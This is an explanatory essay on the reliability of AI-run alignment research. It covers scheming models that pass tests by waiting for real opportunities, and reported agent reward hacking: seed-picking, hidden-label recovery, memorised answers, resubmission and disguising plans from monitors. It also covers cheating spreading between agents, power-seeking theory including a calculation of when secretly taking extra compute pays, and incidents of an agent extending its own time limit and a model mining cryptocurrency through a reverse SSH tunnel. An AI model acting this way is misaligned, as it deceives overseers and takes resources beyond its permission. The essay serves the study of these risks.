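Bowkis and colleagues build on this argument to explain how their chain of AI agents could lead people to trust a dangerous AI even if no agent is scheming. They start with the problem that nobody can directly measure whether a powerful AI would turn on people. Researchers can instead use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or experiments on model organisms, which are models trained to have a dangerous trait so that people can study it. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real AI. For example, they have to judge whether a test that catches a model organism trained to sabotage code would also catch a model that had learned sabotage without anyone intending it.

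Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, because people can tell a right answer when they see one. In a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, for which they had little evidence. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Science usually corrects its mistakes through further experiments. But if the mistake is an overoptimistic safety assessment, people may discover it only after they have deployed a misaligned AI.

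Having AI agents do the research could make mistakes harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents also produce more research than people do, which leaves less time to review each result.

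Even if every paper is correct, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together, the papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but they may all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models acquire their characters. Papers can also share mistakes because the agents have the same weights and training data, or because the reviewers have the same biases. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

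### Passing five tests

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same circumstances.

The same is true of tests. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. They give it five tests, each of which catches 70% of schemers and never flags an honest model, and it passes them all. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the remaining chance that it is scheming is:

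(0.2 × 0.3⁵) / (0.2 × 0.3⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%

If all five tests miss the same 30% of schemers, any schemer that passes one will pass the rest. The other four tests add nothing, and the remaining chance is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

The second figure is more than 100 times the first, although the test results are identical. Even a small chance that the tests share their blind spots greatly increases the risk. If that chance is 10%, and otherwise the tests are independent, the risk is about 0.80%. Five more tests of the same kind would reduce it only to 0.74%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a shared blind spot.

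A different kind of test would help more. In the case where the risk is 7%, a sixth test that caught only half of the schemers the others had missed would reduce it to 3.6%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often favour safety techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest, even if they are less reliable. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

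It can be hard to tell whether tests are independent, and comparing them two at a time isn't enough. Suppose three tests each miss half of all schemers. The first two are independent, and the third misses a schemer exactly when the first two both catch it or both miss it. Any two of these tests will both miss a quarter of schemers, just as independent tests would. But a quarter of schemers will also get past all three, compared with an eighth if all three tests were independent.

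Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, borrowed from research on safety cases, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The networks can include only the connections that someone has thought of. People could also base their assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks those papers, people have to trust its choice.

The 70% in the example would be hard to establish too. Researchers can measure how often a test catches model organisms, but a model that started scheming on its own might hide it better.

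### What a clean result is worth

A clean test result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much less likely. Suppose one possible model gives a harmful answer to a proportion *p* of prompts and a safer one does so for a smaller proportion *q*. If the model under test gives no harmful answers to *n* prompts, people should multiply their odds that it is the more dangerous one by:

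((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))ⁿ

If a model's harm rate is either one in 100 prompts or one in 200, seeing no harm in 138 prompts halves the odds that the higher rate is correct. If the possible rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, halving the odds takes about 139,000 prompts. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare catastrophes.

Better tests need far fewer attempts. If a test provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. But a scheming model that waits for a real opportunity would never misbehave in the tests, and neither would an honest one. Then *p* and *q* are both zero, the formula gives 1, and the odds stay the same however many prompts people try.

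*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a 2026 forum post, explains how a model might recognise a real opportunity to do harm. An alignment test has to be safe, so researchers limit the harm the model could do, while a useful deployment gives it at least some power to affect the world. A clever model could look for this difference and behave well whenever it was unsure. It would need to recognise only some of the real opportunities, not every test.

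Researchers can make tests more realistic by using data from past deployments or faking the responses of outside tools. But if they never run a test with dates a year in the future, a scheming model could wait for such a date before misbehaving. They also can't directly measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use without deploying it. A schemer that can tell the difference could pass five apparently different tests for the same reason.

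A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. In the five-test example, the tests never flag an honest model, so a single failure proves that the model is scheming. Experiments are therefore better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. Carlsmith thinks automated research would be valuable for revealing danger even if it could never align a superintelligence, because the evidence could help persuade people not to build one.

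### Predicting dangerous cases from safe ones

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world, but he doesn't think this makes experiments inadequate. In his example, he knows enough about someone called Bob to be confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher knife, even before handing him one. People routinely use situations they have seen to predict ones they haven't, so anyone who calls experiments inadequate on these grounds needs a reason to think that this situation is importantly different.

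In the story of Bob the mock dictator, Bob had a reason to behave well that would disappear once he had real power. Whether the same is true of an AI depends on why it behaved well in the tests. A new opportunity may change little if the AI has no wish to harm people, but if it was waiting for an opportunity, its good behaviour was never evidence that it was safe.

Carlsmith also responds to the worry that a superintelligence could take over as soon as it existed, before anyone could study it. He expects that it would at least be easier to contain if people gave it nothing to do and only examined its internal workings. If it couldn't take over immediately, they could directly study any problems its new abilities caused instead of guessing from weaker models.

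Another objection is that tests can detect a problem without fixing it. If developers keep retraining a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may only have taught it to lie undetectably. Carlsmith replies that training the model directly to satisfy the detector is much more likely to hide the problem than training it in some other way and using the detector only as a check. Suppose that training against one of the tests in the earlier example cut the share of schemers the test caught from 70% to 10%. If the model then passed, the risk that it was a schemer would fall from 20% to only about 18%. The risk would have fallen to 7% if developers had used the test only as a check.

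Some people think that aligning a superintelligence requires a depth of understanding that experiments can't provide. Carlsmith points out that experiments provided much of the understanding behind rockets and nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares give the counterexample of Newtonian mechanics, which passed a huge number of tests but gives wrong answers near the speed of light. Small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, were the only warning. But astronomers found that anomaly by careful measurement, and AI agents that ran many experiments might find similar warnings about alignment. Developers would then have to take a small anomaly seriously despite much evidence that their methods worked.

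In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes how people might practise making such predictions. Suppose an AI can press a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developers train it not to press the button, but during training it never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict what it will do when it meets one, they can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then introduce them one group at a time. If the AI leaves the button alone each time, the developers have little reason to expect it to act differently around Dolphins fans. Researchers could similarly study how AIs trained on easy tasks behave on harder ones that people can still judge, and use the pattern to predict how they will behave on tasks that people can't judge.

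Agents could test far more of these transitions than people could, which is a good reason to let them run experiments. But these tests work only if the AI being tested isn't trying to mislead anyone. A schemer waiting for a better opportunity would leave the button alone with every group of fans. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem, and thinks studying behaviour alone may not rule out scheming in advanced AIs. Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, but he doesn't think they can count on fooling an AI smarter than they are. Tools for reading an AI's internal reasoning might help, if they become good enough.

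The dangerous situation must also resemble the safe ones. A new group of football fans is probably similar enough to earlier groups, but a real chance to take over the world may be unlike any safe test. Carlsmith suggests making this change smaller by not increasing an AI's abilities just as it first gets dangerous opportunities. People also wouldn't have to predict the behaviour of a vastly superhuman AI from today's models, because each generation would only have to be safe enough to help with the next. This makes each prediction easier but requires more of them. If ten generations each had an independent 1% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. Carlsmith doubts that people can remove every element of "stepping into the unknown".

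### Would an oracle have the same problem?

An oracle asked whether a new AI was safe would have the same problem. It might reason about the evidence better than people could, but nobody would have run the decisive experiment, so it would have to rely on the same indirect tests. The proposed Scientist AI, as Dung and Mai describe it, would state how uncertain it was. That would be useful, but people could check its probabilities only on questions they could settle another way. If five of the oracle's arguments depended on one mistaken assumption, they would be no more independent than the five tests. The oracle could suggest a sixth test with a different blind spot, but people would have to run it.

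It is easier to judge whether an oracle is safe than whether an agent is. Carlsmith notes that people who keep an AI in a box, or use it only for very narrow tasks, can avoid exposing it to most or all situations in which it could do catastrophic harm, so they have fewer dangerous situations in which to predict its behavior. An agent with code execution, credentials and a large computing budget could encounter many more. But the oracle's advantage shrinks as people come to rely on its answers. If they ask it whether to release a more powerful AI and believe a false "yes", the result could be as bad as if an agent had sabotaged the research.

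## What do AI researchers do to the scores they are judged by?

An AI that receives a score after every attempt learns about the scorer as well as the problem. Suppose an agent is training a model to spot lies, and the score jumps when the model starts calling long statements false. The agent may have discovered something about lying, or only that the test's writers made the false statements longer. An agent that just wants a higher score can use either discovery. An oracle under the no-feedback restriction might suspect the same flaw, but it couldn't confirm it and build on it.

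Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. A score can also be misleading without any hacking, because an agent that makes enough attempts will eventually get a good score by luck.

### The best of 150 useless attempts

Suppose 150 models answer a test of 200 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. Each has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest score will be well above 50%. For *n* independent scores from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, estimate how many standard deviations above the mean the highest will be on average:

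(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

With 150 attempts, the best score will be about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best coin-flipper will therefore average about 59%, although it knows no more than the others. The figure would be 1.54 standard deviations for ten attempts and 3.24 for a thousand, so the advantage from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. It shrinks faster as the test gets longer. With 5,000 questions, the best of the 150 would score only about 52%.

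Real experiments show the same pattern. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much researchers gain by trying several random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of a training run such as the order of the examples, and reporting the best result. Picking the best of 10 seeds raised AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model, by 0.016 on average, and picking the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second gain is about 1.6 times the first, as the formula predicts. The effect practically disappears on datasets with 5,000 examples.

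If an agent repeatedly keeps whatever scores best, luck can inflate its score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite when it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. When the set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

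A lucky result also affects later work. *AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automated experiments with recommendation systems, describes a "KEEP ratchet", in which an agent accepts a false improvement and then builds on it. Hu and Tang saw signs of a different effect, in which the loop rejects real improvements because a lucky version is hard to beat on the questions it was lucky on. They suggest scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

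### Hacks that none of the researchers predicted

The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess whether a program was correct from how hard the problem was.

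On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often the right one. On the coding task, the researchers had collected programs from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, then found which groups tended to be correct.

Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs. That would be sensible in ordinary software work, but here it let them avoid the problem they were supposed to study, which was how to learn from an unreliable teacher.

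Other hacks used the scoring server. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also recovered the hidden labels of the five test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

The agents budgeted their attempts to fit any practical limit on submissions and used the same hacks. When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new hacks.

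Harder test questions and questions from another source didn't expose the shortcuts either, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. A new dataset could still share a pattern with the old one, and people can only use it as a test if they know the correct answers.

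### Writing the method down first

The later Anthropic study, on ten alignment failures, had more protection against cheating. Each agent described its method in a paper that contained no results, and the system locked the text before training began. When the agent posted its score, the original paper was posted with it, so the agent couldn't get a lucky result and then invent a theory that seemed to predict it.

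The monitors checked the training data and made sure that the code matched the paper. Their approval covered only that exact version of the code, so the agent had to ask again after any change. The evaluator did not score code without approval. The held-out data was in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

After the runs, another monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that it caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same model again in the hope of a higher score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top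 three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the cheating that the monitor noticed. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its reward might manipulate the evaluations or tamper with the scoring. They also didn't run the same agents without the safeguards, so it's hard to tell how much cheating the safeguards prevented.

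An agent that writes its method down first, and describes it honestly, can still run it five times and keep the best score, which is the most common offence. Even if no agent does this, picking the top method on the leaderboard has a similar effect, so people have to test the winner again on something that wasn't used to choose it.

### What a held-out test can and can't do

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents the same task, and the agents behaved very differently. They had to write a program that used an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone was reciting. As they worked, they could run a scoring script on 258 recordings, and its failure reports included the expected answers. Each agent did the task three times.

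OpenAI's Codex averaged an error score of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code. But much of Codex's lead came from writing the answers to individual recordings into its programs. Its finished programs contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude's contained none.

In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test and told both agents about it. They also removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, but because several things changed at once, this can't be attributed to the held-out test alone. An agent can't copy an answer it never sees, whether or not it knows about a final test. Codex, the agent that had memorised answers, was also better at writing a general program. Its average error on the held-out test was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude.

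Agents don't always overfit, which means producing a method that works much better on the test they used than on new data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, sometimes over several hundred attempts. The agents saw only a score for each attempt, and performance on unseen data rose with that score. When the researchers instead gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than performance on unseen data.

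Bertran and colleagues caught these cases by having another agent summarise each method in at most 128 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the summary, without access to the test. It failed for all 38 overfitted models and for only 6 of the other 64. A summary that short can describe a good training recipe but can't hold hundreds of memorised answers. It can also describe some shortcuts, such as "choose the most common answer", so this check would probably miss the one that Anthropic's agents found in mathematics.

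Another option is to give the agent less information. In a second version of the experiment, the server revealed only whether each model beat the previous best. The agents did at least as well with this single bit of feedback as they had with a numerical score. If an agent makes at most 50 submissions and must stop after seven improvements, it can reach the seventh improvement through only about 14 million different sequences of replies. Its final model can depend on the test questions only through that sequence, so the gap between its accuracy on the test and its true accuracy is probably no more than:

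√(ln(2*N* / *δ*) / (2*n*))

Here *N* is the number of sequences, *n* is the number of test questions, and *δ* is the permitted chance of error, which Bertran and colleagues set at 0.05 divided by seven. With 5,000 questions, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. With 200 questions, about the average for the safety tests in Anthropic's later study, it is more than 23 points, which is too wide to be very useful. Agents may be least likely to fool people on the large datasets used in ordinary machine learning, but many alignment tests are much smaller.

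### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The record of a run can look very different from its scores. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects, each carried out by four to six Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The system scored each submission on a held-out test, whose questions the agents couldn't see, and posted the result to a leaderboard. The agents saw these scores as they worked, so they could still learn from the test.

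Arcadia Impact studied the agents mainly through check-ins. In each one, staff copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model rated how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie in a check-in, but many answered frankly.

In the first project, the agents taught a model groups of linked concepts, such as the colour red, dogs and triangles. A model that had learned a group could fill in missing concepts from the others. The scores rose steadily, but the check-ins showed that some agents had lost focus, although the researcher, who knew the task well, had reported that none had. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and had started working directly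 on the held-out test. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. It explained that only its best result counted and that it would have stopped much sooner without the competition.

None of this did much damage to the project, but the researcher had missed it. Arcadia Impact suspects that people who already think they know how a run went will ask their AI tools to look for evidence that they are right.

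The second project went best because its test was mistakenly made too easy. The agents had to install a backdoor, or hidden trigger, that would survive further fine-tuning without harming the model's general abilities, and they reached the top score immediately. With nothing left to gain on the leaderboard, they made up harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor last. The same thing happened when Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one fewer agent.

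Arcadia Impact thinks the agents did better because they could no longer pursue the letter of the task and so pursued its spirit. That is plausible, but the evidence is one project and one repeat. Relying on it would also be risky, because when agents write their own tests, people have to judge whether the tests are any good, and the agents' writing was becoming hard to follow. One agent wrote that its submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

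The third project had no clear measure of success. The agents were to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers were picking up Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the drafts. The agents soon found that the judges scored inconsistently, giving the same text both 5.75 and 3.0. They then submitted the same draft again and again instead of looking for more evidence. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

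The researchers tried three ways to stop the agents from resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score. When they asked the agents to try something new, the agents reworded the post slightly, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. When they changed how the score was calculated, the agents worked out the new formula, ran practice debates on local models and concluded that the new scores were noisy too. Finally, the researchers supplied their own draft as a starting point. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to resubmitting.

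An AI researcher that treats a correction as less important than its score is hard to supervise, whatever its reason. These agents were arguably being obedient, since their original prompt told them to maximise the score and they followed it when later instructions conflicted with it. Arcadia Impact adds that assigning a conclusion in advance may have suggested that misrepresentation was acceptable. The scoring rule would have been easy to improve. If the leaderboard had averaged all the scores for identical drafts instead of keeping the best, resubmitting would have gained the agents nothing on average.

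A second run, with a different Claude model and no interventions, ended much the same way. But after one agent restarted with a fresh context, it stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online alignment forum. When it lost first place, it went back to trying to raise its score. Resetting an oracle after each answer, as proposed in 2012, would have erased this kind of habit, but here seeing the leaderboard was enough to bring it back.

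### Cheating spreads through shared work

AI researchers that share their results can learn to cheat from one another as well as learn useful methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions before each one. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty visible test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

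When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

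Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can.

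The cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

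Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label a cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may also depend on the setting, since in someone else's experiment an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The task also put unusual pressure on the agents to cheat, because they couldn't pass otherwise. In most alignment projects, an honest method can at least raise the score.

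Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never appears in the record as a success. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Agents also use a shared record to avoid repeating one another's failed experiments, and deleting too much would make that harder.

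## Does a computing budget give a research agent reasons to seek more?

A research agent can also raise its score honestly by running more experiments, which takes computing power. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might seize computers to make its answers more accurate. A research agent starts with a computing budget and keeps a record of its results, so it can estimate how much another hundred runs would improve its score.

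### Different goals, same means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He was warning that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm if people didn't design it carefully.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips would both benefit from more computers. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

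Even a modest goal could give an agent a reason to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check that there really are 32, then check again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. A research agent with a good method could likewise keep running experiments to make sure there isn't a better one.

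The paperclip example works only if the agent gives up nothing by running the checks. Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they are hard to get or if rivals already hold them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need to become more intelligent.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a related result in a simplified setting called a Markov decision process. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and each action determines the probability of moving to each state next. A reward function assigns a reward to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

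Suppose an agent must go left or right and can't turn back. Going left leads to one outcome, while going right lets it choose among three. If the four outcomes get their values at random from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent will therefore go right three times in four, even though nobody gave it a preference for that side.

The result doesn't require random values. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest number on the right. In the six where left is best, swapping the left outcome's number with one on the right makes right best. Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. Roughly, if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour right as favour left. This is what they mean by writing that "most"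 reward functions favour keeping options open.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do, on average, across a range of goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, the best of two 0.67, and the best of three 0.75. More options give the agent more power, though each new one adds less than the last.

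An agent that is shut down can't reach any other outcome afterward, so avoiding shutdown keeps its options open. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. They also conjectured that optimal agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources, such as computers, at the expense of others, but this has not been proved.

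The conditions are also demanding. The agent must be optimal and know what state it is in, and the environment must have the right symmetry. Counting rearrangements of rewards treats them all as equally likely, but designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends a version of the result to slightly suboptimal policies.

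### What another hundred runs are worth

We can estimate how much a research agent would gain from more computing power. Suppose it tries ideas at random and keeps the best, and the quality of its ideas follows a normal distribution. The formula used earlier for lucky scores now describes real differences in quality. The best of 100 ideas will be about 2.51 standard deviations better than the average idea, and the best of 200 will be about 2.75 better. The second hundred ideas add about 0.24 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the gain from the first hundred. Going from 1,000 ideas to 2,000 adds only 0.19.

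More runs always help in this model, so an agent has no reason to stop seeking them if only its final score counts and the runs are free. If its goal takes spending into account, it will stop at some stage, because each further point costs more. Suppose each run costs $20 and one standard deviation is worth 5 points on a test. The second hundred runs cost $2,000 and add about 1.2 points, or roughly $1,700 per point. The next two hundred cost about $3,600 per point.

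A cap on computing prevents extra runs, but they could still be useful to the agent. This hardly matters if the agent can't get around the cap. But if the cap is a number in a file that the agent can edit, the agent has a reason to change it, and its developers have to rely on a rule against doing so.

Whether breaking the rule pays depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an agent has used its 100 permitted runs and could secretly take 100 more, but will be left with the score of an average idea if its developers find out. If *p* is the chance that they do, breaking the rule pays only if:

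(1 − *p*) × 2.75 > 2.51

This is true when *p* is below about 9%. For an agent that has used ten runs and could take ten more, the threshold is about 18%. A smaller grant therefore creates a stronger incentive to cheat, so developers who grant less computing power need to be better at detecting theft.

These calculations assume an agent that breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain. A model trained to follow instructions might obey without considering the gain. It might also break a rule that it has lost track of.

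### Worth having and worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that a resource would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent would try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, the fact that computing power would be useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would try to get it.

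The reply that a superintelligence would find resources much less costly to acquire assumes something about what the AI wants, because a cost, as Gallow points out, is something an agent doesn't want. The thesis was supposed to work without such assumptions.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. He represents them with a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He then asks whether Sia, given *n* options, has a greater than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular one. He finds that she is biased toward options that leave less to chance, that preserve her current desires and that give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources.

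The bias toward more choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow warns that it isn't the same as a bias toward resources or power. For a research agent that is offered free computing time, the two would coincide, since it could leave the extra processors idle. Stealing the time is different because the outcome is uncertain and an agent that gets shut down has no choices left. Two of Gallow's three biases would seem to count against a risky theft.

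Other philosophers object to different parts of the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. This challenges the second of Gallow's biases but doesn't directly concern computing power.

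These objections matter less for a research agent than for an AI with unknown goals. The agent's developers have told it to raise a score, and more runs would raise the score it can expect, which is all that "promoting" the goal needs to mean. Gallow allows that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the possibility aside to examine the general thesis. If an agent does want a higher score, the case for expecting it to value computing power doesn't depend on random desires. His remaining objection is that the agent must also find the extra computing power worth the effort and risk of getting it.

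Another reply is that trained models aren't optimal planners with random goals. They learn from human writing, and developers then reward particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expect their main conclusions to generalise because reinforcement learning pushes policies toward optimality.

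This reply is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast of what today's models will do. But a model that isn't an optimal planner may still learn to take resources if doing so happens to earn a reward during training. So far, the evidence on how often this happens consists mostly of a few incidents.

### A time limit in the code

Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built the AI Scientist, a system that proposed machine-learning ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. They limited how long experiments could run. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

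The agent also used far more resources than it needed. In one run, it saved a copy of the model after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, presents this as an AI breaking out of its constraints. The system did try to get around a constraint, but this looks more like a shortcut on one task than a drive for resources. Its job included editing experiment code, and a longer time limit would have let the current experiment finish. Neither account describes it saving up time for later work. The extra copies and processes look like programming mistakes, since they didn't obviously help with anything.

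The same readiness to change code was sometimes useful. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and in every successful run the system noticed the error and fixed it. The system may have treated the time limit as another problem stopping its code from working.

### Cryptocurrency on the training servers

The incident at Alibaba is harder to explain. Developers there were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that writes code and uses tools, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, the developers at first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. When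 they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that ROME itself had called the tools and run the code responsible.

ROME used some of the graphics processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In one case, it also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside computer. Because such a tunnel starts from inside a protected network, a firewall that only blocks incoming connections won't stop it, and someone outside can then use it to send commands back in. Nobody had asked for the mining or the tunnel, and ROME didn't need either to complete its tasks.

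This is the most suggestive known case, because cryptocurrency is a general-purpose resource and a connection to the outside could help an AI escape control. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it is unclear what goal the mining would have served. It took computing power away from ROME's training, and the developers' account doesn't mention ROME spending any money or giving a reason for wanting it.

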